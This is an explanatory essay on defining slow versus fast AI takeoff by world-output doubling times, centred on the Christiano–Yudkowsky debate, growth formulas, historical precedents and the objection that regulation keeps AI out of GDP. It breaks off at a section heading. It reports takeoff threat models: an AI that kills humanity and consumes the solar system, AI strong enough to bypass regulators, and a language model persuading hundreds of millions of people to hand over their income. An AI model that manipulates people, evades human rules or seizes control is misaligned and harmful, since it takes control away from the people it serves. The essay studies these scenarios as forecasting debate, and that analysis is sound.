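# Defining slow AI takeoff by economic doublings, and the objection that regulation would keep AI out of GDP

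## Why people tried to define AI takeoff by economic growth

In writing about the future of AI, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. How fast that happens is a separate question from when it starts. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses "timelines" for when transformative AI arrives and "takeoff speed" for the pace of what follows. Someone could expect takeoff to begin in 2030 or 2090 and, in either case, to last a weekend or a decade.

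In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on a blog. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Scott Alexander summarizes both positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades and no single moment when it "happened". Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own help with research would turn it into superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a few hours to a few years.

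Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, took over the case for gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay posted on 24 February, he argued that takeoff would more likely be slow than fast, though Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and Christiano joined that evening to debate him. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took part in the discussions that followed, and MIRI published the transcripts in November and December 2021. The September exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the main record of the dispute over economic growth.

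### What the two camps disagreed about

Both men expected superintelligence to transform the world beyond recognition. They disagreed about what the world would look like just before it.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. So incredibly intelligent AI should arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

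Yudkowsky granted the first step, because it is always true on a loose enough reading. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was an almost critical pile that produced hardly any power. He called the second step invalid, because a forerunner with 95% of the ideas need not have 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. His favourite example was the chimpanzee, which he reckoned has at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

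Christiano had answered the chimpanzee case in the essay by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large possible gain in those abilities could go unrealized until it happened to evolve. AI developers, he argued, will be pushing for usefulness at every stage and will make such gains as soon as they can. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can open up a huge range of new domains at once, whether or not anything is selecting for that. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee case is weak evidence. That seems fair, though it only removes an argument for fast takeoff and gives no reason to expect a slow one.

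The rest of the debate tended to go the same way. Yudkowsky would bring up Bitcoin, the Wright brothers or the atomic bomb, and Christiano would bring up the Industrial Revolution, ships or chess programs, which improved along a steady curve. Alexander calls this reference class tennis. It had already been going on for years. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), published on the same day as Christiano's essay, the AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace remarked that the debate had changed disappointingly few minds. The two sides lacked a prediction that they disagreed on and that a third person could check.

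### World output, real growth and doubling time

Christiano proposed defining takeoff by the growth of world output, which is the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced for final use worldwide in a year. Economists also call world output gross world product (GWP) or world GDP. Counting only goods and services for final use avoids counting flour twice, once on its own and again as part of the bread. Inflation-adjusted, or "real", growth is zero if every price doubles but production stays the same.

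A growth rate translates directly into a doubling time, the number of years output needs to become twice as large if the rate holds. For a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, the doubling time is

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

At 3% annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0296). At 4%, it doubles in a little under 18. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano put recent world growth at 3–4% a year, and Alexander uses a doubling time of about 25 years, so the world economy doubles perhaps three times in a lifetime.

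In Christiano's sketch of the fast view, growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% a year "without stopping at 30%". At 30% a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months. At 3,000%, it multiplies by 31 in a year and doubles in about ten weeks.

Yudkowsky said the sketch did not match his view. He mainly expected growth to continue at around 5% a year, with no year of 3,000% growth, until the AI killed everybody within seconds and converted the world to its own purposes. He thought world GDP tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that an AI able to build its own microscopic factories was one of the few things that could leave the trend without anything pushing it back. Both men were at least making predictions about GDP growth, which Christiano expected to rise well before the end and Yudkowsky expected to stay roughly the same.

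### Why a measurable test seemed worth having

The words "slow" and "fast" had meanwhile picked up too many meanings to be of much use. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected the ones then in circulation after finding that people who argued for a slow or a fast takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Among them:

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom went by the clock. He timed the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity, and called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.
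- Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing largely about concentration, that is, whether a single project would outrun the rest of the world or many would advance together.
- Barnett himself, building on Grace's work, asked about continuity: does AI develop roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress?
- Tobias Baumann, another writer on AI risk, proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger fraction of the world's economic activity.
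- For others the point was surprise. Progress might come without warning, or people might see it coming and fail to act.

A takeoff that is slow by one definition can be faster by another. Barnett classes Hanson's view as "slow" takeoff but puts the word in quotation marks, because Hanson thought AI could make the economy double on a timescale of months. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years and then over one, though that sounds like Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff.

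Thresholds of intelligence are also hard to define. The classic definition of takeoff speed uses two of them, measuring the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that both are hard to pin down, and that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming what it can achieve in the real world. She prefers to define takeoff speed by outcomes outside the AI companies, specifically by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. She also considers world output an important measure, though one with its own complications.

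The same difficulty came up in the 2021 conversation. Christiano asked whether one could at least measure how fast AI systems were improving from year to year, and Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires as methods improve, or holding spending fixed and tracking the quality of the results. He thought this was easy enough for a single game like Go, where players have numerical ratings, but conceded that the hard part might be combining results across tasks into a measure anyone cares about.

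Dollar value is a crude way to add up different kinds of progress. It measures better translation, cheaper solar panels and faster chip design in the same units, and national statistical offices already publish the totals. Christiano said later that night that dollar value had been his only general way of saying whether something was a big deal. He also wanted predictions on record. Yudkowsky had been saying that events kept surprising people who held views like Christiano's, and Christiano replied that nobody could claim this without having said in advance what they expected. The criterion therefore uses two numbers that can be read off a graph. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

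### Why "slow" is a misleading word for it

In a section of his essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Most people who hear "slow takeoff" will instead imagine a long wait, or perhaps think it means that nothing dramatic will happen.

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that slow takeoff means AI's large effects come "sooner". He pointed out that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect those effects to come later, counting from the present. The effects come early only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and people place that moment at different dates depending on how they think intelligence scales. In the graph he considered correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks, climbs gently, and peaks later.

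Suppose a believer in fast takeoff expects superintelligence in 2040 with little upheaval beforehand, and a believer in slow takeoff expects it in 2055 with upheaval from 2045 onwards. The second person expects upheaval to start ten years before superintelligence, while the first expects almost no lead time. But the second person's upheaval also starts five years later than the first's if both are counted from today. Yudkowsky is right that "sooner" leaves the starting point unstated. This doesn't change Christiano's meaning, because he was claiming that upheaval would come before superintelligence, and that order is the same from either starting point.

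People still disagree about whether slow takeoff goes with later dates. Cotra thinks it probably does. The LessWrong writer Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects the opposite, because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps build the next, whereas in a sudden one nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. In a later essay, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander observes that a "slow" takeoff is in one sense bound to be faster, since its curve is higher at every point. That holds if both curves reach the same place on the same date, which is the assumption Yudkowsky objected to.

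Raemon's larger worry was that policymakers, who were starting to hear these terms, would predictably take "slow" to mean that they had plenty of time. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The older terms have stuck, but Christiano's criterion at least gives them a definite meaning. It also leaves room for a third position, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", in which world growth never accelerates to a very high level, perhaps never passing 30% in a year. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now hold some version of this view, often while expecting AGI within a few years. Believers in slow takeoff expect much faster change. On their view, as Cotra describes it, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

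### What hangs on the answer

Alexander describes what each side's view would mean for people trying to prepare. If takeoff is slow, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test systems that are a little below human level, and governments have time to get involved. But several states and large companies have strong AI at once, so ordinary political and economic competition determines the outcome. There are many chances to influence that outcome, but no single point of control.

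If takeoff is fast, respectable people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. The technical work needed to make it safe has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error on similar systems, and the outcome depends on whichever group builds it first. Alexander concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more they should focus on building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

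Cotra also argues that a six-month lead in AI is a modest commercial advantage if AI speeds up technological progress only slightly, but could amount to a lead of centuries in weapons technology if the speedup is extreme. The leading country could then probably impose its will on everyone else.

Yudkowsky doubted that upheaval would help as much as this suggests. Christiano had written that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19. In his view, the US drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace during the pandemic, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had secured their own doses. He had the same institutions in mind when he argued that rules and slow adoption would keep AI out of GDP. He also told Christiano that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him, because he thought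 everyone would die whether it rose or fell. Even in the gloomier scenarios, he saw only a tiny benefit in Christiano conceding the point six months before the end, but Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

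## The four-year and one-year doubling test

In his essay, Christiano predicts that world output will double over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. He adds, "Similarly, we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." Takeoff is slow if the prediction comes true, and fast if a one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it.

To double in *n* years, output has to grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 each year, which is 9% for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four years, 41% for two years and 100% for one year. For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow at about five times its present rate throughout. Christiano thought that merely "very powerful" AI might bring growth of about 50% a year, and that growth would take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100%.

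### Some growth paths

Suppose world output starts at 100 and grows by 3%, 3%, 20%, 20% and then 150% in five successive years. Output goes to 103, 106, 127, 153 and then 382. It more than doubles in the fifth year, after rising by only 53% over the previous four. This is a fast takeoff, even though output had already grown by 20% a year for two years.

Now suppose annual growth is 3%, 30%, 30%, 30% and then 150%. Output rises from 100 to 103, 134, 174, 226 and 566. It has more than doubled by the end of the fourth year, so this takeoff is slow, even though growth in the fifth year is the same as in the previous example.

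People living through either path would know that something extraordinary was happening well before the last year. The paths differ in how much growth accumulates before the jump. Starting from 3% annual growth, the world needs four years at 20%, three years at 30% or two years at 50% to pass the test. A shorter burst at any of these rates may give plenty of warning, but the takeoff would still count as "fast".

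The companion clause can give a different answer from the main test. If annual growth is 3% for eight years, 50% for the next three, and then 150%, output doubles over the four years before the 150% year, so takeoff is slow by the main test. But output also doubles in the first two years of 50% growth, after rising only 27% over the previous eight. Takeoff is therefore fast by the companion clause, because growth jumped from 3% to 50% without passing through the rates in between.

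It's unclear how far Christiano meant his "etc." to go. The next test up would require a sixteen-year doubling before a four-year doubling, and the path with three years at 30% fails it if growth had never exceeded 3% before then. A single earlier stretch of sixteen years at 4.4% would be enough to pass, since the wording allows the slower doubling to come at any earlier time, not just immediately before. Most discussion uses only the four-year and one-year version.

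### Steady progress in AI can still mean a fast takeoff

Neither path describes how AI itself is developing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, connects AI development to economic growth with a very simple model. In this model, AI can substitute perfectly for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

If human output is held at 100 for simplicity, AI output might be 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years, making world output 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. World growth then climbs from about 3% to 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Over the four years before the one-year doubling, world output rises from 101 to 200, just short of doubling. Any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this barely qualifies as a slow takeoff.

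If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling comes sooner, when AI output goes from 50 to 200 and world output from 150 to 300. In the four years before that doubling began, world output rose by only half, from about 100 to 150. Ordinary human growth isn't nearly enough to turn that rise into a doubling, so takeoff is fast.

In both versions, AI output grows by the same factor every year, and takeoff is slow if that factor is about three or less. Steady improvement in AI therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. The model is crude, and it would overstate growth if AI were much better at some kinds of work than at others.

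### How sharply growth can accelerate

In his essay, Christiano also describes growth that accelerates smoothly, but he doesn't work out how sharply it can accelerate before takeoff counts as fast. The derivation below is not his, and he may have had a different model in mind.

Let Y be world output, and suppose that its growth rate is proportional to Y raised to some power b:

growth rate = k × Y^b

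If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

To find how long output takes to go from Y to 2Y, add up the time that each small increase takes. An increase of dy takes dy ÷ (k y^(1+b)) years, and the total is

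D(Y) = (1 − 2^(−b)) ÷ (k b Y^b).

The next doubling starts from 2Y. Replacing Y with 2Y multiplies the result by 2^(−b), so each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before.

Because growth keeps speeding up, if any four-year interval before the first one-year doubling contains a doubling, the last such interval does. The doubling that ends as the one-year doubling begins takes 2^b years, so it fits into four years exactly when b is at most 2. A smooth takeoff is therefore slow as long as each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before.

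| b | Each doubling takes | Length of the doubling just before the one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of the last | 1.4 years | slow |
| 1 | half of the last | 2 years | slow |
| 2 | a quarter of the last | 4 years | slow, just |
| 3 | an eighth of the last | 8 years | fast |

The condition does not depend on the number of years. If b is at most 2, an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year one, and a forty-year doubling before a ten-year one. Christiano's companion clause and his "etc." therefore add nothing to the main test when growth is smooth, though they matter when it is uneven.

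*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano calling AI "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". Hyperbolic growth fits slow takeoff, though the name may seem odd, because the test is about the ratio between one doubling time and the next, and b can be anything up to 2. With b equal to 1, an economy that doubles in 24 years next doubles in 12, then 6, 3, 1.5, and so on, so that infinitely many later doublings fit into the 24 years after the first. The formula has to break down at some point, but the world would have changed beyond recognition long before then. This path still passes the test comfortably, because the doubling just before the one-year doubling takes only two years.

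The same shape makes it hard to say whether such growth is "continuous". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that world GDP over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic pattern. Growth was continuous in that it followed a single trend, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast" and links them to Christiano's view.

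Christiano's phrase "currently experiencing" is more doubtful. Growth in world output did accelerate greatly over the last 10,000 years, according to a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report's explanation is that more output supported more people, more capital and better technology, which together raised output more than proportionally. In the late nineteenth century, with the demographic transition, richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people, and capital and technology alone didn't give the same increasing returns. In the richest economies, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

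So the hyperbola describes the long past better than the last century and a half. AI could restart hyperbolic growth, because a society that can build AI workers can again turn output into labour. But the condition on b applies only if the restart is smooth. If growth jumps straight from 3% to 150%, takeoff is fast no matter what b is before or after the jump.

### Has world output ever failed the test?

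The four-to-one ratio also makes it possible to compare AI with earlier economic revolutions, which took centuries or millennia. In April 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this comparison in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* to examine whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the study's corresponding author, and his colleagues took estimates of world output from a Wikipedia table, most of which came from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that goes back to one million BC. At each date they checked how long output had taken to double. If it had taken *n* years, they looked for a doubling that took at most 4*n* years and ended before the *n*-year doubling began.

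They found two exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, apparently without ever having doubled in as few as 24,000. This period includes the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

The second exception rests partly on extrapolation. Output grew by $0.6 billion in the 15,000 years before it, but a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, a doubling would take about 45,000 years, well over 24,000, and if growth had been speeding up, earlier growth would have been even slower. AI Impacts therefore thought a 24,000-year doubling was unlikely, but described the records as fairly sparse.

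The Middle Ages also came close to failing the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but it had not doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1300. The period passes because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. The two end dates give different results because output declined between 1100 and 1300, which wiped out some of the earlier gains.

On these figures, every economic doubling in the last 5,000 years came after a slower doubling that took at most four times as long. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. A fast AI takeoff would be unlike any economic growth since the early farming era.

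Both ancient exceptions rest on weak figures. The early output estimates assume that output per person hardly changed, so they are in effect guesses about population, at dates that can be thousands of years apart. A different guess for one date could create or remove an exception. AI Impacts also noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there after an update that September.

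Christiano had once said he set his threshold to break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed him to the AI Impacts result, he agreed that this was wrong. He was somewhat sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the ancient accelerations less sharp, but he thought a ratio of four still wouldn't look that crazy. He then compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up about 10,000 times. It seems from this evidence that a fast takeoff would be very unusual, but that history doesn't rule it out.

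### Cases the wording leaves open

The definition is less precise than it looks in several situations, including when the two intervals overlap. If the four-year doubling only had to end before the one-year doubling ended, almost every takeoff would count as slow. Over the four years ending with any one-year doubling, output doubles in the last year and presumably grows a little in the other three, so it more than doubles overall. A four-year window shifted slightly earlier would therefore still contain a doubling, and it would end before the one-year doubling does.

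The test is therefore meaningful only if the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins. Christiano's word "complete" suggests this reading, and AI Impacts adopted it explicitly. The forecasting site Metaculus worded its version of the companion clause more loosely. Its question *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) concerns only which doubling finishes first.

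With annual statistics, a four-year doubling that finishes before a one-year doubling finishes must do so at least a year earlier, so the two can't overlap. In the eight-year and two-year version, they can still overlap by a year. Suppose growth runs at 3% for a long time and then goes 30%, 30%, 150%. The two-year doubling consists of the last two years. Output slightly more than doubles over the eight years ending with the second 30% year, so the answer is yes under Metaculus's wording. If the eight years have to end before the two-year doubling begins, output rises by only 60%, and the answer is no.

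Recovery from a slump causes a different problem, because output can double without any new technology. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and reconstruction raised it to 120 over the next four years, output would have doubled but would be only 20% above its old peak. If AI raised annual growth from 3% to 150% a decade later, the takeoff would count as slow because of the rebuilding. A deeper slump with a quicker recovery could even produce a one-year doubling, which would count as a fast takeoff even if AI played no part in it.

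In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant discounts the growth after 1350 as an artefact of recovery from various disasters. In 2021, when Christiano suggested betting on a year of 10% growth, Yudkowsky raised a milder version of this objection. He wanted to exclude 10% growth "on paper" that followed a pandemic year with no growth.

The obvious fix is to measure growth from the highest level output has ever reached. For example, a Metaculus question listed alongside *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks when world GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year. Under the same rule, the doubling test would require output to reach twice its previous peak. The reconstruction from 60 to 120 would no longer count, since the peak was 100.

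The world might also never have a one-year doubling. If growth rose to 25% a year and stayed there, output would keep doubling every three years or so. Someone who reads Christiano's sentence as a claim about order would probably call this slow, because the four-year doubling happened and no one-year doubling came before it. But the sentence can also mean that both doublings will happen, and people reconstructing Yudkowsky's view have read it that way. On their reading, the prediction is much more demanding, because AI has to transform the economy for four years and then transform it even faster before anything ends the process.

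If growth never reaches 19% a year, neither "slow" nor "fast" makes much sense as an answer. Christiano treated a future with no great acceleration as a separate possibility, along with one in which a single dominant power halts growth before output ever doubles in four years. Forecasters seem to do something similar. Metaculus users gave the main test a 57% chance in one copy of the page for *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), while Metaculus showed only 43% for any four-year doubling before 2050. A four-year doubling that comes before a one-year doubling can't be more likely than a four-year doubling of any kind, so many forecasters must be setting aside worlds where neither happens, or looking past 2050. Allowing three outcomes (slow, fast and no takeoff) is cleaner than forcing the last into one of the others.

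The test is hardest to apply to the scenario Yudkowsky expects, in which growth is ordinary until humanity suddenly goes extinct. If world output means goods and services for people, it then drops to zero and never doubles again, so the test could not classify the scenario that people had in mind when they argued about fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* avoids this problem by allowing for GDP "as measured by AIs" after humanity's extinction, so that whatever the AI builds for its own purposes counts as output.

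Yudkowsky made much the same offer. He was willing to count an AI consuming and transforming the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling of world output, and to argue on that basis that no four-year doubling would come before it. This stretches the meaning of output a long way, since nobody would be left to buy anything and there would be no prices. But it makes his scenario a clear case of fast takeoff, so the two men give opposite answers to the same question.

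Whether a takeoff counts as slow can depend on whether output is measured annually or daily. Suppose growth runs at 3%, 20%, 25% and 30%, so that output doubles over four years, and the AI takes over the solar system on the second day of the fifth year. Annual figures show a completed four-year doubling before the explosion, so takeoff is slow. With daily figures, the first one-year interval that contains a doubling runs from the second day of the fourth year to the second day of the fifth. The four-year doubling would have to be complete before that interval began, but output had risen by only about 60% in the previous four years, so takeoff is fast. Annual figures are the more sensible choice because they count all the growth before the takeover toward the four-year doubling.

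## Yudkowsky's objection: rules and slow adoption keep AI out of output

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave opposite answers to the doubling test partly because they disagreed about what happens after someone builds a useful AI. Christiano thought people would use it and output would rise, while Yudkowsky thought regulators, voters and cautious companies would keep most of it out of the economy until AI was strong enough to ignore them.

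### The argument from weaker AI to a four-year doubling

Christiano didn't number the steps of his argument, but it depends on at least these five:

1. Before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful.
2. The merely very powerful AI will be almost as useful, both for growth and for war.
3. People will deploy it widely.
4. Wide deployment will raise measured world output.
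5. Years will pass before the incredibly powerful AI arrives, which is long enough for output to double.

Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, and his essay argues that they have good reason to invest early. If someone could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much to train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and would have enjoyed "6 months of absurd profits".

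Someone who expects a fast takeoff could object that deployment lag, the time between a technology working and people using it widely, will delay every weak AI, while a superintelligence will deploy itself at once, so that output jumps. Christiano replied that the lag will shrink gradually. Yudkowsky and Christiano quote him as saying that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, but in between there will be AI that takes "an intermediate length of time". If companies need ten years to reorganise around today's AI and a superintelligence would need a week, then some AI in between should take two years, and later AI six months. Presumably the lag shrinks because better AI does more of the deployment work itself, such as learning the job and writing the connecting software.

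Yudkowsky used the chimpanzee to attack the second step. His regulatory-barrier objection is a separate argument that doesn't depend on his being right about usefulness. It is mainly a reason to think people would not deploy the AI widely, but it is also a reason to doubt that deployment would raise output much or that there would be enough time. His example was flawless machine translation, which could plausibly arrive years before AGI and which plenty of people would pay for. But most barriers to trade, migration and hiring across borders are not language barriers, so they would remain.

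Yudkowsky attributed most deployment lag to slow adoption, slow regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". Better AI doesn't shorten these delays, because the people causing them aren't waiting for better AI. He therefore expected the lag to stay about the same while AI improves, then vanish when AI no longer needs anyone's permission. Christiano expected the lag to shrink gradually.

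Yudkowsky also expected a sudden jump for reasons unrelated to regulation. For example, AI research might hit on a core of general intelligence, or self-improving AI might pass a threshold like the one at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. His objection about regulatory barriers could be right even if AI improved perfectly smoothly.

### Where permission is the limit

Yudkowsky's main example is vaccines. He wrote that "we can already design a vaccine in a day" and that the rest of the time is bureaucratic, so he asked what good it would do for an AI to design one in an hour. If everything after the design takes two years, an AI that cuts the design time from a day to an hour does that step 24 times faster, but patients get the vaccine only 23 hours sooner out of 731 days, a saving of a little over 0.1%.

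He thought the same of AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said that by 2021 it was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding those shapes, but it hadn't had much effect outside the laboratory.

"Bureaucratic" describes the two years loosely, since some of that time is spent finding out whether the vaccine works and some on making it. This weakens Yudkowsky's case against regulators, but it doesn't help Christiano much. If AI can't shorten the wait, it adds little to output during that time, whatever the reason for the delay.

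Yudkowsky then asked Christiano what AI was supposed to build. He said that the costs of aircraft and medical technology are mainly regulatory, and that "building houses is illegal anyways." He gave no figures, and the remark about houses is an exaggeration, since people build houses in every rich country. But he needs only the weaker claim that planning rules cap the number of houses in the places where people most want to live. If they do, cheaper construction mostly raises the price of land with planning permission and barely changes the number of houses.

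Yudkowsky also used his open-borders example to argue that the prospect of enormous gains, on which Christiano was relying, isn't enough to get a technology adopted. If doubling GDP is such a big deal, he said, governments could open their borders and let people build houses. Workers who move from a poor country to a rich one usually produce and earn far more, so free migration could raise world output enormously without any new technology. Governments refuse anyway, and Yudkowsky concluded that they would refuse AI too.

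The comparison with immigration is a good reply to anyone who thinks economies always take up profitable opportunities. But voters have reasons to oppose immigration that don't apply to a machine in a warehouse. The comparison seems strongest where AI would visibly take people's jobs or change their neighbourhoods, and weakest in factories and data centres that most people never see. Christiano and Cotra emphasised such places in their replies.

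Yudkowsky also doubted that clever investors would make AI's impact arrive early. In a second conversation, on 20 and 21 September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company whose troubles were shaking financial markets that week. Yudkowsky said he had read about them several weeks earlier. He asked why wise investment should force AI's impact to come early and smoothly if markets with so many traders and such low barriers to entry still react late. Christiano pointed out that the stock market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise and said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande itself. The episode is fairly weak evidence either way, because a market can be slow to price in bad news about one company and still be quick to fund a profitable technology.

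### Why no country would break ranks

If one country allowed what the others banned, AI could transform its economy and the rest might have to follow. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depended on the barriers being much the same everywhere. He said that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators "all make the same mistakes with an almost perfect precision". He added that people could never coordinate this well on purpose. He didn't explain why the barriers are so uniform.

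The uniformity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a country with 2% of world output welcomes AI and output everywhere else stays flat. For world output to double in four years, that country's economy would have to become 51 times as large, which means growing by about 167% a year. A city-state that welcomed AI could therefore become very rich without world output coming close to doubling in four years.

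A country or bloc that let AI in and produced 20% of world output would have to grow sixfold to double world output on its own, which takes about 57% a year over four years. That is still extraordinary, but only a little above the 50% that Christiano thought very powerful AI might bring. China produces somewhat under a fifth of world output. Yudkowsky's remark was about the developed world, so he would need to show that China would also keep AI out or let it in too slowly. Christiano thought some jurisdictions might well refuse to build things but found it improbable that the whole world would.

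### E-gold and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky argued that the economy has come to reject small improvements and "only rewards amounts of cleverness large enough to bypass bureaucratic structures". He used digital currencies as an example. American authorities prosecuted the people who ran e-gold, an online currency backed by gold. Nobody can profit from making e-gold 10% better, because e-gold is already illegal. Someone has to invent Bitcoin, which has no company to prosecute. Bitcoin held off regulators for long enough to reach a value of a trillion dollars and to draw in huge amounts of electricity and computing hardware.

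If this is right, steady progress in AI doesn't produce steady growth. Repeated 10% improvements at something illegal add nothing to output until one gets the AI past the barrier, and then their effects all arrive at once. Christiano had said that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing out of nowhere, and he guessed that Yudkowsky's answer was bureaucracy. Yudkowsky agreed that bureaucracy was part of his answer.

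Yudkowsky did expect AI to make money in areas with little regulation. If he had to bet on a sudden leap in income, he said, he would pick something like Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, or chatbots that act as romantic companions. He could imagine such companions becoming a $100 billion industry within ten years, which would be about 0.1% of the world's roughly $100 trillion output. He also described a future, though not as his main prediction, in which a copy of some later language model persuades hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income. This would earn trillions of dollars and attract trillions in investment.

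Yudkowsky's Bitcoin example works against him in one respect. Bitcoin's inventor got around financial regulators worldwide with an ingenious design and ordinary computers, without superhuman intelligence. So getting around regulation can take far less intelligence than taking over the world. Yudkowsky could answer that money is unusually easy to move online, whereas houses have to be built in places inspectors can visit.

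### Many linked steps

Yudkowsky expected total output to respond weakly to AI even where its use is legal. In Christiano and colleagues, he described world GDP as "the sum of more little things than almost anything else", with many interdependent stages of production. A great improvement in one stage leaves the others unchanged. He called this a major reason to expect AI not to affect world GDP much until AGI can bypass the existing economy entirely.

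A simple calculation, which is not his, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let *s* be the share of all production costs that AI can reduce, and suppose AI divides those costs by *f*. If every product still needs the same mix of steps, the cost of making it falls from 1 to

1 − *s* + *s*/*f*.

If AI makes its share of the work, *s*, free, costs fall to 1 − *s* of their original level, so the same resources can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Making a fifth of the work free raises output by 25%, while doubling output requires eliminating half of all production costs. This calculation leaves out the further gain from people switching towards whatever had become cheap, but it also assumes, optimistically, that every worker and machine set free finds equally productive work elsewhere.

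Yudkowsky suspected that having ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world GDP much, though he thought he could easily be wrong about this. When Christiano described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, Yudkowsky accepted that the spending could add hundreds of billions a year to world GDP, which is less than 1%. He also imagined the production of computing capacity starting at 2.5% of world GDP and quadrupling. This would add about 7.5% to world output (he rounded it to 10%), but he would find it far more alarming than its effect on GDP would suggest, because the extra chips could help to build stronger AI.

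By itself, the point about linked steps applies mostly to narrow AI. An AI that can do nearly any intellectual work could improve most of the steps at the same time, which might leave few bottlenecks. The point supports Yudkowsky's objection more strongly when combined with his claims about permission. Even if AI designs a block of flats, finds the money, orders the materials and manages the site, the project still needs the planning committee's approval, so a legal barrier at one step is enough to hold up all the others.

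### AI that can ignore the rules

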